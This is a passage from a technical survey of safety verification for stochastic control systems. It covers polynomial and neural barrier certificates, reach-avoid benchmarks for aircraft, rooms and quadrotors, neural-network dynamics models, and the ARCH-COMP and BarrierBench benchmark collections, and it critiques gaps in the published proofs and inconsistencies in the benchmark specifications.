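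The noise is Gaussian with variance 0.01 in each variable. The safe set is $[1,3]^3$, the aircraft starts in $[1.5,1.6] \times [2.5,2.6] \times [1.5,1.6]$, and the target is the part of the safe set with $u \ge 2.7$.

The coefficient $-1$ on the pitch rate is an artefact of the time step. In continuous time, damping shrinks the pitch rate to about 14% of its initial value in 0.1 seconds, but the discrete model flips its sign. Without control, the aircraft would leave the safe set in one step. Linear feedback prevents this, but neither paper gives its gains or specifies how the control enters the equations, so nobody can rebuild the benchmark from the text alone. The gravity term also multiplies the pitch rate, whereas in a standard aircraft model it multiplies the pitch angle.

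Each entry below gives a bound for the fixed controller, with the certificate's degree and the time in seconds.

| $H$ | One certificate | One-shot | Sequential, uniform | Sequential, tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.066 (12; 19) | 0.556 (6; 59) | 0.826 (20; 288) | 0.746 (20; 216) |
| 20 | 0.086 (12; 27) | 0.886 (8; 717) | 0.956 (20; 685) | 0.906 (20; 514) |
| 30 | 0.056 (10; 15) | 0.906 (8; 864) | 0.946 (16; 493) | 0.886 (16; 370) |

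The degrees come from the tables in the November paper. The paper's text gives degree 12 for the bound of 0.956, but the tables give degree 20 for that run and a bound of 0.856 for degree 12.

In the March simulations the controller succeeded 99% of the time, so a bound of 0.066 reflects the weakness of the certificate rather than the controller's performance. The sequential certificates' advantage does not come mainly from their higher degree. At $H = 20$, with both at degree 12, a single certificate gives a bound of 0.086 and the sequence gives 0.856. At $H = 10$, eleven quadratic polynomials with 110 coefficients in total gave 0.316, while the single polynomial of degree 12 has 455 coefficients.

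The gap between 0.826 and 0.99 may be partly real. The bounds rise with the horizon, so ten steps may be too few for some flights, and the March paper does not say how long its aircraft simulations ran.

When the optimizer could also choose a quadratic controller, the sequential bound at $H = 10$ rose to 0.941 at degree 10. The one-shot method reached 0.948 at degree 4 but took about twice as long. As with the learner-verifier loop, a high score can come partly from changing the controller.

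### The same dimension at a hundred times the cost

The three-room model also has three state variables, but its programs take far longer. These are the times in seconds at $H = 10$:

| Method | Degree | Aircraft | Three rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One certificate | 6 | 1.3 | 327 |
| One-shot | 2 | 8.8 | 429 |
| Sequential, uniform | 4 | 3.0 | 685 |

The cost formula depends only on dimension, degree and horizon, so it predicts equal times.

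The printed equations do not explain the difference either. Both reach-avoid papers call the room model polynomial but print only a two-room version, and that is linear:

$$T_1' = 0.929\,T_1 + 0.031\,T_2 + 0.4, \qquad T_2' = 0.031\,T_1 + 0.898\,T_2 + 0.4,$$

plus noise. Mazouz, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026), in *StochasticBarrier.jl*, a software toolbox for barrier functions, used the same constants for three rooms and classed the system as linear. Their safety certificate took 0.27 seconds at degree 4 and 11 seconds at degree 6.

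The printed model is probably incomplete, because it has no control input, although both papers synthesize controllers for it. In the ring of rooms, the heater's effect depends on the room's temperature, which makes the closed loop quadratic. If the input entered the same way here, a certificate of degree 6 would produce a step condition of degree 12. But an aircraft certificate of degree 12 took only 19 seconds, so the higher degree would still leave a factor of about 18 in running time unexplained.

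The units may also matter. At a temperature of 20 degrees, a monomial of degree 12 is about $4 \cdot 10^{15}$, close to the limit of ordinary floating-point precision, whereas on the aircraft it is at most about 530,000. Rescaling the temperatures to $[-1, 1]$ would test this.

For three rooms, the sequential method gave a bound of 0.716 at degree 6 in 927 seconds. The one-shot method gave 0.74 at the same degree in 5,989 seconds in March, but hit the 1,000-second limit in November. With synthesis, the sequential bound was 0.791, and the one-shot bound in March was 0.99 after almost four hours. For two rooms, the highest sequential bound was 0.976, at degree 24.

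### Quadrotors with six and eight variables

Both quadrotor models go back to *Piecewise Stochastic Barrier Functions* (2024) and describe small deviations from hovering. The sideways motion has four variables, position $y$, velocity $v$, roll angle $\phi$ and roll rate $p$:

$$\dot y = v, \qquad \dot v = g\phi, \qquad \dot\phi = p, \qquad \dot p = L_c/I_x .$$

Here $g$ is gravity, $L_c$ the control moment and $I_x$ the moment of inertia. The six-dimensional model adds height and vertical velocity. The eight-dimensional model instead adds a second set of four equations for forward motion, with pitch in place of roll. The time step is 0.01 seconds. In November the noise had a standard deviation of 0.01 in every variable.

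A full quadrotor model is much larger. *Convex synthesis and verification of control-Lyapunov and barrier functions with input constraints* (2022) treats one with 13 states and no noise. A joint search for a certificate and a controller of degree 5 ran out of memory on a machine with 128 GB.

For the eight-dimensional model at $H = 20$ and degree 8, Mazouz and colleagues report 0.952 for a fixed controller and 0.978 with synthesis. The 2024 paper tested safety on this model over ten steps. Its SOS method proved nothing at degree 2 and ran out of memory at degree 4. A piecewise-constant certificate on 128,000 cells reached 0.56 in almost eleven hours.

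In the eight-dimensional quadrotor model, the sideways and forward equations share no variables, the noise is independent, and the 2024 control law for roll uses only sideways variables. With such a controller, the model is two separate four-dimensional systems, so the probability of staying in a box is the product of the probabilities for each system. At degree 8, each system needs 495 monomials instead of 12,870, which reduces the computation by a factor of about 17,600. A target that the quadrotor must reach on both axes at once would couple the two systems, but the appendix gives no initial or target sets for this model. The six-dimensional Van der Pol system in the same paper consists of three independent oscillators.

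The task also lasts only 20 steps, or 0.2 seconds, in which a quadrotor at the speed limit of 1.5 moves only 0.3 across a range 4.5 wide. The controller has little influence on roll in that time. A roll rate within the limit of 0.1 changes the angle by at most 0.001 per step, which is a tenth of the noise. Over 20 steps the angle drifts by about 0.045, against a limit of 0.1.

The one-shot method reportedly ran out of memory on this model even at degree 2. This is puzzling because 21 quadratic certificates in eight variables have only 945 coefficients in total, and the same method handled 5,115 on the aircraft. The failure therefore probably comes from the implementation and is weak evidence about one-shot optimization itself.

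### A gap in the reach-avoid proofs

Some of the reported bounds are too high to be true. One of the two-dimensional test systems in both reach-avoid papers is

$$x_1' = 0.75\,x_1 + 0.15\,x_2 + \omega_1, \qquad x_2' = -0.15\,x_1 + 0.5\,x_2 + \omega_2,$$

with noise of variance 0.01 and a safe set that requires $|x_2| \le 0.5$. From the permitted initial state $(1.7, -0.1)$, $x_2$ averages $-0.342$ after two steps, with a standard deviation of 0.113. It is below $-0.5$ with probability 0.08, and the target is still out of reach one step earlier. No valid bound can exceed 0.92, but the November tables go up to 0.995. For two rooms, the bound of 0.976 compares with a simulated success rate of 0.85 in March. The two papers' one-shot results for these rooms agree closely, so they seem to describe the same system.

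The certificate runs may have used less noise than the papers state. The theorem also has a gap, because it requires every $R_i$ to be non-negative everywhere and at most $\alpha_i$ on unsafe states. With Gaussian noise, every state outside the safe set has to count as unsafe, so each $R_i$ must be bounded there. A polynomial that is bounded outside a box must be constant, and a constant certificate cannot prove safety.

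A positive bound is possible only if the unsafe set is a limited region around the safe one. Beyond that region, $R_i$ grows without limit, and its huge values enter the expectation as if they indicated success. High degrees make this worse. For example, a polynomial of degree 24 that stays between $-1$ and 1 on $[-1, 1]$ can reach 1.5 million at 1.2.

Dropping the non-negativity condition looks like an easy repair, because the induction never uses it. $R_i$ could then fall towards minus infinity far from the safe set, as in a related condition that Cao and colleagues discuss. Another repair is to use bounded noise and make the unsafe region wide enough to contain every possible step. Until someone reruns the benchmarks with one of these repairs, the reach-avoid figures for the aircraft, rooms and quadrotors are solver outputs, not proofs. The safety results do not have this problem, because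 a barrier function can grow without limit outside the safe set.

The time-invariant theorem also lacks a counterpart to the condition on $R_0$. A system that never moves satisfies the theorem's step condition with any $R$, so the bound can be close to 1 even though the system never reaches the target. Cao and colleagues discuss a version for unlimited time, which assumes that the system eventually leaves the safe states outside the target. On the aircraft, a single certificate therefore did far worse than the sequence, despite having fewer conditions to meet.

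The synthesis theorem in the March paper seems to have a minimum where it needs a maximum. As printed, it requires the step condition to hold in every safe state outside the target under every permitted action, which would make the choice of controller irrelevant. The condition only needs to hold in all of these states under one controller. A user can avoid relying on the theorem by fixing the synthesized controller and verifying it separately.

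The solver does not always find the best certificate. For the aircraft at degree 24, one type of certificate gave 0.90 for unlimited time but 0.70 for 30 steps. The unlimited-time certificate is also allowed in the 30-step problem, so the best 30-step result must be at least 0.90.

### What a neural controller would need

A neural policy makes the closed loop non-polynomial, so these programs do not apply to it directly. One remedy is to describe the network by polynomial constraints. A ReLU neuron with input $s$ and output $y = \max(0, s)$ satisfies

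$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge s, \qquad y\,(y - s) = 0,$$

and no other $y$ does. *Synthesis and SOS-based Stability Verification of a Neural-Network-Based Controller* (2025) uses such a description for a two-wheeled inverted pendulum and suggests that the approach could handle hundreds of neurons. *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) treats the same kind of closed loop. Both prove stability without noise. Adding noise should be possible, because the solver can compute the expectation with the action as an extra variable.

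The problem grows because each neuron adds a variable. Two state variables and 100 neurons give 5,356 monomials at degree 2 and about 410 billion at degree 8. The high degrees that helped on the aircraft would be infeasible unless the certificate depends only on the state and the proof uses the neuron variables sparingly.

The other remedy is to cut the state space into cells and bound the closed loop on each one between two linear functions. The StochasticBarrier.jl toolbox accepts such bounds, but this approach requires a grid again. On a four-dimensional unicycle with a controller that is neither neural nor polynomial, the toolbox's SOS method ran for half an hour on 1,250 cells and proved nothing. A piecewise-constant certificate on the same cells gave 0.64 in 15 seconds.

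## Systems whose dynamics are themselves a neural network

Equations of motion are not always available. Engineers can instead train a neural network on recorded or simulated motion to predict the next state, and add noise to the prediction:

$$x_{t+1} = N(x_t) + v_t .$$

Here $N$ is the trained network and $v_t$ is zero-mean Gaussian noise. In *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions*, Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues (2022) call this a neural network dynamic model and search for polynomial barrier functions that bound the probability of leaving a safe set.

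They trained ten such networks for five systems. Three come from OpenAI Gym: the pendulum, the cartpole (a cart that balances a pole) and the acrobot (two linked rods with a motor at the joint between them). The other two are models of the Husky, a wheeled robot that has to stay in its lane. The training data were successive states of each system under an existing controller. $N$ therefore describes the closed-loop system, controller included, so a new controller requires a new network.

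### From a network to a polynomial program

Mazouz and colleagues avoid adding a variable to the SOS program for every neuron:

1. They cut the safe set into cells.
2. On each cell, bound-propagation software computes two linear functions, $\underline{N}(x)$ and $\overline{N}(x)$, that enclose the network's output.
3. They replace the output with a free variable $y$ and require only that $(\overline{N}(x) - y)(y - \underline{N}(x)) \ge 0$ in each coordinate. This holds exactly when $y$ lies between the two functions.
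4. An SOS program finds a barrier function $B$ of degree 4 with $\mathbb{E}[B(y+v)] \le B(x) + c$ for every $x$ in the cell and every permitted $y$.

For $n$ state variables, the program has $2n$ variables, whether the network has 64 neurons or 512. A large network still makes the problem harder because it widens the gap between the two linear functions, so the barrier function has to work for many values of $y$ that the network never produces.

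### The 2022 benchmarks

The table lists results on the finest grid for each network, and also on a coarser grid for the deepest pendulum network. Times are in minutes and exclude training.

| System | State variables | Hidden layers × neurons | Cells | Bound | Time | Bound with safety controller | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 1 × 64 | 480 | 0.995 | 0.4 | not needed | |
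| | | 2 × 64 | 480 | 0.919 | 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.4 |
| | | 3 × 64 | 480 | 0.788 | 0.5 | 0.993 | 0.5 |
| | | 5 × 64 | 480 | 0.124 | 0.4 | 0.951 | 0.3 |
| | | 5 × 64 | 1,920 | 0.492 | 6.3 | 0.951 | 5.4 |
| Cartpole | 4 | 1 × 128 | 3,840 | 0.599 | 225 | 0.985 | 164 |
| | | 2 × 128 | 3,840 | 0.331 | 225 | 0.997 | 160 |
| Husky | 4 | 1 × 256 | 4,800 | 0.539 | 346 | 0.953 | 302 |
| | | 2 × 256 | 4,800 | 0.384 | 401 | 0.951 | 275 |
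| Husky | 5 | 1 × 512 | 1,728 | 0 | 171 | 0.951 | 161 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 1 × 512 | 288 | 0.088 | 26 | 0.951 | 12 |

The bounds without the safety controller appear to cover only one step, though the paper does not state the horizon of these experiments. A barrier function guarantees a safety probability of at least $1 - \eta - cH$ over $H$ steps, and the two-layer pendulum has $c = 0.079$. With $H = 2$, its bound could be at most 0.842, which is below the reported 0.919. Over ten steps, the same barrier function would guarantee only about 0.21.

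A one-step guarantee does not need a barrier function, because the linear functions confine the mean of the next state to a small box. The probability that Gaussian noise pushes the state out of the safe set follows directly from that box.

The safety controller adds an action $u$ to the prediction $N(x)$, giving $x' = N(x) + gu + v$, where $g$ is a given matrix. It acts only in cells that need a larger allowance $c$ than the threshold of 0.95 permits. On the two-layer pendulum, it acted in every cell of a 120-cell grid but in only 24% of the cells of a 480-cell grid. Many interventions on the coarse grid were therefore due to loose bounds rather than real danger.

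With linear bounds, the controller reduced $c$ to $10^{-6}$ on every network that needed it. Extending the horizon to 1,000 steps would then lower the guaranteed safety probability by only 0.001. The value 0.951 is frequent because the algorithm stopped once it reached its threshold, so it is not the limit of the method.

A linear program picks the action that moves the next state closest to the minimum of $B$. Mazouz and colleagues argue that this also minimizes an upper bound on the allowance, on the grounds that SOS polynomials are convex. Not all SOS polynomials are convex, however. For example, $(x^2-1)^2$ is a square with two separate minima. The algorithm recalculates the allowance after choosing the action, so the mistake can lead to a worse controller but does not invalidate the bound.

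Two of the benchmarks differ from the machines they are named after. The usual cartpole has one motor, which pushes the cart, but in this benchmark the safety controller can also accelerate the pole directly.

The acrobot's state contains the cosine and sine of each angle, and the verified region restricts the cosines to $[-0.1, 0.1]$ and the sines to $[-0.6, 0.6]$. The squares of an angle's cosine and sine always add up to 1, but in this region they add up to at most 0.37, so the acrobot result covers no state a real acrobot can be in.

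### Depth and width

The four pendulum networks have the same state variables and width. With 480 cells each, going from one hidden layer to five lowers the bound from 0.995 to 0.124, while the time stays at about half a minute. Extra state variables mainly increase the time. With 960 cells each, the one-layer cartpole took 17.7 minutes and the five-layer pendulum took 1.7 minutes, but the cartpole had the higher bound, 0.375 against 0.259.

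Some of the decline with depth may be real, because each network learned slightly different dynamics. Without the safety controller, the three-layer pendulum left the safe set in one 100-step simulation. But quadrupling the number of cells from 480 raised the five-layer bound from 0.124 to 0.492, and the true probability does not depend on the grid. Loose bounds therefore account for at least 0.368 of the five-layer shortfall at 480 cells.

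A small example shows how the looseness builds up. If the input $s$ of a ReLU neuron ranges over $[-r, r]$, its output lies between the lines $s/2$ and $(s+r)/2$. Two such neurons can reproduce their input exactly, since $s = \mathrm{ReLU}(s) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-s)$, but the lines only show that the result is within $r/2$ of $s$. The next layer therefore has to allow for inputs up to $1.5r$, and its own error is larger in proportion. After $k$ layers that change nothing, the error is

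$$(1.5^k - 1)\,r ,$$

or $0.5r$ for one layer and $6.6r$ for five. Getting the five-layer error down to the one-layer level would take cells 13 times narrower, and so about 170 times as many in two dimensions. The software that Mazouz and colleagues used, α-CROWN, can adjust the slopes of the lines to each cell, which reduces this growth.

The effect of width is harder to judge because each system has its own width and no experiment varies it alone. A neuron adds error only if its input can change sign within the cell, and its outgoing weights determine how much error it adds. Splitting each neuron into two copies, each with half the outgoing weights, doubles the width without changing the function or its bounds. Greater width therefore loosens the bounds only if it brings more sign changes or larger total weights, but it always makes them slower to compute.

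Inserting layers that change nothing and duplicating neurons would both make good tests of a verifier, because neither alters the true probability of success.

### Neural barrier functions

A network can also serve as the barrier function. In *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions*, Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti (2022) trained barrier networks with three hidden layers of 128 neurons for systems whose dynamics are given by ordinary equations. Their verifier uses linear bounds for each cell of the state space instead of one Lipschitz constant for the whole space.

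For each pair of state and noise cells, the verifier computes a linear upper bound on $B$ at the next state. Averaging these bounds over the noise gives a linear function of $x$ and requires only the probability of each noise cell and the noise's average contribution there. Subtracting a linear lower bound on $B(x)$ gives an upper bound on the expected increase in $B$. A linear program maximizes this bound over each state cell, and $c$ is the largest of these maxima.

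The verifier uses branch and bound to refine the grid where needed. To check that $B \ge 1$ on the unsafe set, it bounds the minimum of $B$ over each cell. If the minimum lies between 0.9 and 1.3 in one cell and between 1.5 and 1.8 in another, the overall minimum cannot be in the second cell, so the verifier discards that cell. It then halves the first cell along the axis that contributes most to the uncertainty, and repeats the process until the condition holds or the remaining gap is small enough. It checks the other conditions in the same way.

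On a linear system with two variables, the neural barrier function certified a bound of 0.99997, compared with 0.9998 for a sum-of-squares (SOS) polynomial of degree 15. On a two-variable polynomial system, it reached 0.992, compared with 0.681 for the best SOS result. On a three-variable model of a steered car, it reached 0.870, while SOS gave no useful bound. The neural method took a few hours on each system, while SOS took minutes on the linear one.

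Gaussian noise can carry the state out of the bounded region on which the network works. Mathiesen and colleagues set $B = 0$ outside that region, which treats an exit as harmless, although their definition of safety requires the system to stay in the safe set. These bounds therefore cover only the unsafe states inside the region. Setting $B = 1$ outside the region would count exits as failures.

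### Piecewise constant barrier functions

*Piecewise Stochastic Barrier Functions* does set $B = 1$ outside the safe set, and gives $B$ a constant value $b_i$ on each cell inside it. The expected next value of $B$ from a state $x$ is then

$$\sum_j b_j \Pr[\text{next state in cell } j] + \Pr[\text{next state unsafe}].$$

The network affects the result only through upper and lower bounds on these probabilities. Finding the best values $b_i$ against the worst probabilities within these bounds is a linear program. Of the three available solvers, one handles the whole program at once, another alternates between proposing values and finding probabilities for which they fail, and the third uses gradient descent.

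The paper compares these solvers with SOS and neural barrier functions on a pendulum network over ten steps. The times below are in seconds and, for the piecewise methods, include the time spent bounding the probabilities.

| Method | Bound, 120 cells | Time | Bound, 480 cells | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piecewise, whole program | 1.00 | 7 | 1.00 | 67 |
| Piecewise, alternating | 0.99 | 12 | 1.00 | 81 |
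| Piecewise, gradient descent | 0.989 | 10 | 0.999 | 56 |
| SOS, degree 4 | 0.999 | 8 | 0.999 | 188 |
| Neural barrier function | 0.999 | 4,243 | 0.999 | 4,675 |

The bounds are too close to 1 to separate the methods. The task is also easier than in 2022 in one respect, since the pendulum starts within 0.01 radians of upright instead of 0.087. The paper does not give the depth of the network. The five-layer network from 2022 would be a more informative test.

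The methods' results differ more when there are obstacles. On a two-variable linear system with two small obstacles, an SOS polynomial of degree 30 certified a safety probability of 0.075. With 900 cells, the neural barrier function certified 0.792 and the piecewise one 0.494, because a cell that touches an obstacle counts as entirely unsafe. With 5,890 cells, both certified 0.929, and computing the piecewise function by gradient descent was about ten times faster than the neural method.

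Later work builds mainly on the piecewise version. *Piecewise Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* assigns each cell an action as well as a value. The StochasticBarrier.jl toolbox by Mazouz and colleagues accepts only additive Gaussian noise. Its benchmarks include a pendulum network, and its piecewise methods run up to a hundred times faster than SOS on systems enclosed by linear functions. Mathiesen (2026), in *Safety verification of discrete-time stochastic systems*, reports that the piecewise methods approach optimality asymptotically, whereas a neural barrier function needs a separate check after training.

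### From the model to the machine

All the guarantees for network models apply to the network $N$. If a real pendulum falls faster than the network predicts, a bound of 0.999 for the network implies nothing about the pendulum. A low training error does not extend the bound to the pendulum, because it is an average over sampled states and does not limit the largest error.

For the Husky, a simulator produced the data for a first network. That network and a learned policy then produced the data for a second, and the guarantee covers only this second network. The gap therefore includes the simulator's error and the error each network adds.

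Suppose the true noise-free dynamics $f$ provably differ from $N$ by at most $\varepsilon$ in each coordinate throughout the safe set. Then the only change the SOS program needs is to lower $\underline{N}$ and raise $\overline{N}$ by $\varepsilon$. With these wider bounds, the variable $y$ also covers the real next state, so the guarantee holds for the real system if the noise model is also correct.

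Model error can weaken a guarantee far more than noise of similar size. For example, the function $B = (\theta/0.209)^2$ reaches 1 at the pendulum's angle limit of $\pi/15$. If the predicted next angle is 0.1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 raises the expected value of $B$ by 0.0023, while a model error of 0.01 can raise it by 0.048, about 21 times as much. This is because noise pushes the angle equally in both directions, while a model error can push it outwards at every step. Unless the controller already lowers $B$ by 0.048 per step, the error would loosen a ten-step guarantee by almost 0.5.

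In *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (2025), Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues show how to prove such an error bound $\varepsilon$. They split the region into boxes, approximate $f$ in each by a linear function with a bounded remainder, and use a network verifier to search for a state where $N$ may differ from $f$ by more than $\varepsilon$. If the true error at that state exceeds $\varepsilon$, the proof fails. Otherwise the linear approximation was too crude, and they split the box further.

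The method handles systems with up to seven variables. These systems have no random noise, but additive noise would not affect the error bound. The method mainly requires linear bounds on $f$ itself. For the Gym pendulum, these bounds come from the known equations, but this source is unavailable for a machine that was modeled with a network because its equations were unknown.

The same idea works for a learned controller. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) starts from a controller that tolerates bounded disturbances and trains a network to imitate it, with a proven bound on the error. Because the dynamics are Lipschitz continuous, a bounded error in the action causes only a bounded error in the next state.

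Without equations, the evidence has to come from data and further assumptions:

- *LUCID* (2025) aims to certify a lower bound on the safety of a black-box system from a finite dataset.
- *A data-driven approach for safety quantification of non-linear stochastic systems* (2024) addresses an unknown noise distribution, using barrier functions that are linear on each cell.
- *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) trains several networks and identifies the states and actions where their predictions are reliable. This relies on the assumption that networks with enough capacity are accurate wherever the uncertainty due to limited data is absent. Networks that share the same mistake would violate it.

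## Shared benchmark collections

None of the main public collections combines random noise with neural controllers. The closest are ARCH-COMP and BarrierBench. ARCH-COMP, a yearly "friendly competition" between verification tools, covers random noise and neural controllers in two separate categories. BarrierBench, a set of 100 systems for testing language models, includes neither.

ARCH-COMP has run since 2017 alongside a workshop on continuous systems and hybrid systems, which mix continuous motion with discrete switches. The participants choose the problems. Under ARCH's call for the 2025 edition, *Applied Verification for Continuous and Hybrid Systems*, anyone can propose a problem and everyone in the group should approve it.

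### The stochastic category

The ARCH-COMP category for stochastic models started in 2018 with five problems: automated anaesthesia, building automation, a heated tank, a lawn mower, and a Mars rover with a helicopter. In *ARCH-COMP18 Category Report*, Abate, Blom and colleagues (2018) tried six tools on them. Most tools handled only one kind of task, so just 7 of the 30 pairs of tool and problem produced a result. Only the anaesthesia and heated tank problems had results from more than one tool.

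Later editions moved toward simpler problems. The *ARCH-COMP23 Category Report* (2023) describes an effort to collect minimal benchmarks, with one or two variables, that every tool can run. There was no 2024 edition. In the *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, Abate, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2025) presented results from six tools, three of them new (IMPaCT, IntervalMDP.jl and PRoTECT). They also added simplified versions of older problems to compare tools that had never run on the same benchmark.

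| System | Continuous state variables | Randomness |
|---|---|---|
| Automated anaesthesia | 3 | Gaussian, variance 0.001, plus a doctor who gives extra doses at random |
| Building automation | 4 or 7 | Gaussian |
| Heated tank | 2 | random failures of pumps and valve |
| Water sewage | 11 | random duration of rain |
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | Gaussian, variance 0.2 |
| Integrator chain | up to 50 | Gaussian |
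| Autonomous vehicle | 7, or 3 when simplified | Gaussian, variance 2/3, in the simplified version |
| Patrol robot | 4, or 2 when simplified | Gaussian, variance 0.75, in the simplified version |
| Package delivery | 2 | Gaussian, variance 0.2 |
| Water distribution network (new in 2025) | 3 | recorded water consumption |

The largest benchmark dimensions are a poor guide to what the tools can do. In 2025, the tools ran the integrator chain with only two or three variables. IntervalMDP.jl ran for 31 hours on the seven-variable vehicle and certified a probability of zero, because no cell of its grid lay entirely inside the target.

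No tool has a result for the water network yet. Its noise comes from 88 days of measurements at a water utility, and the problem does not specify a probability distribution. Anyone verifying it has to choose a distribution first, and the certified bound will depend on that choice.

The 2025 report describes none of its six tools as accepting a neural controller. PRoTECT requires polynomial dynamics. IMPaCT, IntervalMDP.jl, AMYTISS and SySCoRe replace the system with a finite model and compute their own controller for it. hpnmg can use reinforcement learning to choose between discrete options, but in that case it estimates probabilities by simulation. IntervalMDP.jl could probably handle a neural controller indirectly, since it accepts linear bounds on the dynamics in each region, and bound-propagation software can compute those bounds.

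The category seems to have produced no report in 2026. The ARCH workshop's *2026 Edition* page still lists it, but none of the eight papers in the proceedings, EasyChair's *ARCH26*, covers it. PRoTECT and StochasticBarrier.jl took part in other categories instead.

### The neural-network category

The other category did publish a 2026 report. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compare four tools on twelve systems with neural controllers:

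| State variables | Systems |
|---|---|
| 12 | airplane, quadrotor |
| 6 | adaptive cruise control, attitude control of a rigid body |
| 4 | cart with a rotating weight, unicycle, double pendulum, spacecraft docking, navigation around an obstacle, cart-pole |
| 3 | vertical collision avoidance between aircraft |
| 2 | single pendulum |

None of these benchmarks has random noise. The unicycle's acceleration has an unknown error of at most 0.0001, and in the collision-avoidance system the pilot can choose between several accelerations. A proof has to cover every possible error and every choice the pilot could make, however unlikely.

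Success under every sequence of disturbances can be a harder requirement than success with probability 1. The short rule for the noisy pendulum succeeds with probability 1, but a disturbance that always pushes outwards can keep the rod outside the target forever. A tool that treats the noise as a set of possibilities therefore can't prove that the rod reaches the target. The simple rule for collision avoidance works under every sequence of disturbances, so such a tool could in principle prove its success without a supermartingale.

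On the twelve-variable systems, the tools follow a set of initial states forward for a few seconds and don't have to cover the whole state space, so their results don't show that they have overcome the limit of about four variables for grid-based certificates. In the quadrotor problem, six variables start within 0.4 of zero and the other six start at exactly zero. CORA verified it in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach took 58 minutes after splitting the initial set into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach verified it only after shrinking the initial ranges by a factor of 100.

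The networks are small, with at most five hidden layers and a thousand neurons. Still, no tool solved the spacecraft problem, even though its dynamics are linear. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the problem's nonlinear safety condition, a speed limit that depends on the distance to the other spacecraft.

### BarrierBench

*BarrierBench* (Taheri, Taban and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 systems with one to eight variables. The systems are linear or nonlinear and run in discrete or continuous time. In 68 of them, the task is to find both a controller and a barrier certificate. The controllers are formulas, not neural networks, and the system definitions contain no noise.

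A language model proposes each certificate, and software checks it in two stages. It first tests the conditions at 5,000 sample points to reject bad candidates with little computation. Satisfiability solvers then check the conditions for every state. The solvers sometimes work with Taylor approximations of functions such as the sine. In that case, the result is a proof for the original system only if the approximation error is also bounded.

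| | Single prompt | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41 | 90 |
| GPT-4o | 17 | 46 |

Both models are well behind current ones, so these scores are out of date as a measure of what language models can do. The comparison between the columns is also uneven. The baseline gets one attempt per problem, while the full system can propose up to 25 candidates, learns from failed checks, and looks up certificates of similar systems it has already solved. With these examples, Claude solved 49 problems on its first attempt, so the increase from 41 to 49 is a fairer estimate of the benefit of looking them up. Since the database of certificates grows as the system solves problems, a score may also depend on their order.

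Some of the systems are very easy. In one discrete-time example, each step divides the state's distance from the origin by 100. In a controlled example with four variables, Taheri and colleagues give each variable its own unlimited input, so the controller can cancel almost any unwanted motion.

A good score on BarrierBench doesn't show that a method finds useful certificates for noisy systems. In the discrete-time example, the certificate $x_1^2 + x_2^2 - 0.5$ separates the initial and unsafe sets and proves safety forever without noise. To use it as a stochastic barrier function, we have to make it non-negative and scale it to at least 1 on the unsafe set, which gives $(x_1^2 + x_2^2)/0.5625$. This function reaches 0.82 on the initial set, so it cannot prove a safety probability above 0.18, however weak the noise. A higher power of the same expression would give a better bound.

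### What a shared problem has to fix

A common name is not enough to make results comparable. In 2025, four tools ran on the four-variable building, which has two rooms and two radiators:

| Tool | Requirement | Steps | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRoTECT | rooms above 18.9 °C and radiators above 29.9 °C, without control | 10 | 0.999 | 2.2 s |
| IMPaCT | rooms at 19–20 °C and radiators at 30–36 °C | 6 | no probability given | 9.2 s |
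| IntervalMDP.jl | rooms at 19.5–20.5 °C and radiators at 30–36 °C | 6 | at most 0.081 | 0.2 s |
| SySCoRe | first room at 19.5–20.5 °C | 6 | up to 0.973 | 40 s |

These four specifications differ, and the tools ran on three different machines, so we can't tell from the gap between 0.081 and 0.973 which tool is better. PRoTECT's initial set, as printed, lies outside its state space.

According to Abate and colleagues, implementations of the seven-variable building benchmark differ in whether the dynamics include constant terms and a control input.

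The time horizon also affects the results. On the simplified patrol robot, IntervalMDP.jl certified an average probability of at least 0.9998 for reaching the target while avoiding the obstacle, whereas AMYTISS gave a maximum of 0.81. A robot that aims at the centre of the target from nearby hits it with probability 0.57, so the probability of at least one hit in two attempts is 0.81. AMYTISS may therefore have used a horizon of about two steps, although the problem sets no time limit.

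Confusion about the noise can make a result meaningless. The 2018 anaesthesia problem specifies a variance of 0.001, but the discussion of one tool's results gives 5. With a variance of 5, no patient could stay in the safe range for one step with a probability above 0.70, yet the maximum probability reported for the tool was 1. PRoTECT's 2025 bound of 0.95 for the same problem can't be right with the stated variance of 0.001, because a patient who starts at the edge of the safe range can leave it in the first step with probability 0.43. The bound would be plausible if 0.001 were the standard deviation.

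Exact definitions also let others catch mistakes. The three-variable integrator chain may start anywhere in $[-10, 10]^3$ and must keep every variable within 10.1 of zero for five steps. From $(10, 5, 0)$, the first variable moves to 10.5 on average in one step, so the probability of staying safe is below 0.2. PRoTECT's reported lower bound on that probability is 0.75. Numerical error may be the cause, because the certificate's values on the initial and unsafe sets differ by only 0.006, while its terms can reach several thousand.

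A benchmark collection for learned controllers must also supply the policy weights and specify whether a learner-verifier loop may change them and how the controller acts between measurements. The neural-network category provides most of its networks in ONNX, a standard file format. Its problems require the controller to hold each action until the next measurement, but immrax assumes that the controller reacts continuously. On the single pendulum, immrax found a violation, while the other three tools verified the system. Both results can be correct because they concern different closed-loop systems. Sasaki and colleagues want a standard format for the whole problem, since the specifications are still in plain text.

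Hardware is the easiest factor to standardize. *ARCH-COMP'26 Repeatability Evaluation Report* (Holzinger and Ladner, 2026) describes how participants in 2026 submitted their tools as software containers, which the organizers ran on the same machine. Time limits should also be standardized, because CROWN-Reach's quadrotor proof would have counted as a failure under the 30-minute limit that Badings and colleagues used. The results omit tuning time, although CORA's developers adjusted its settings for every benchmark.

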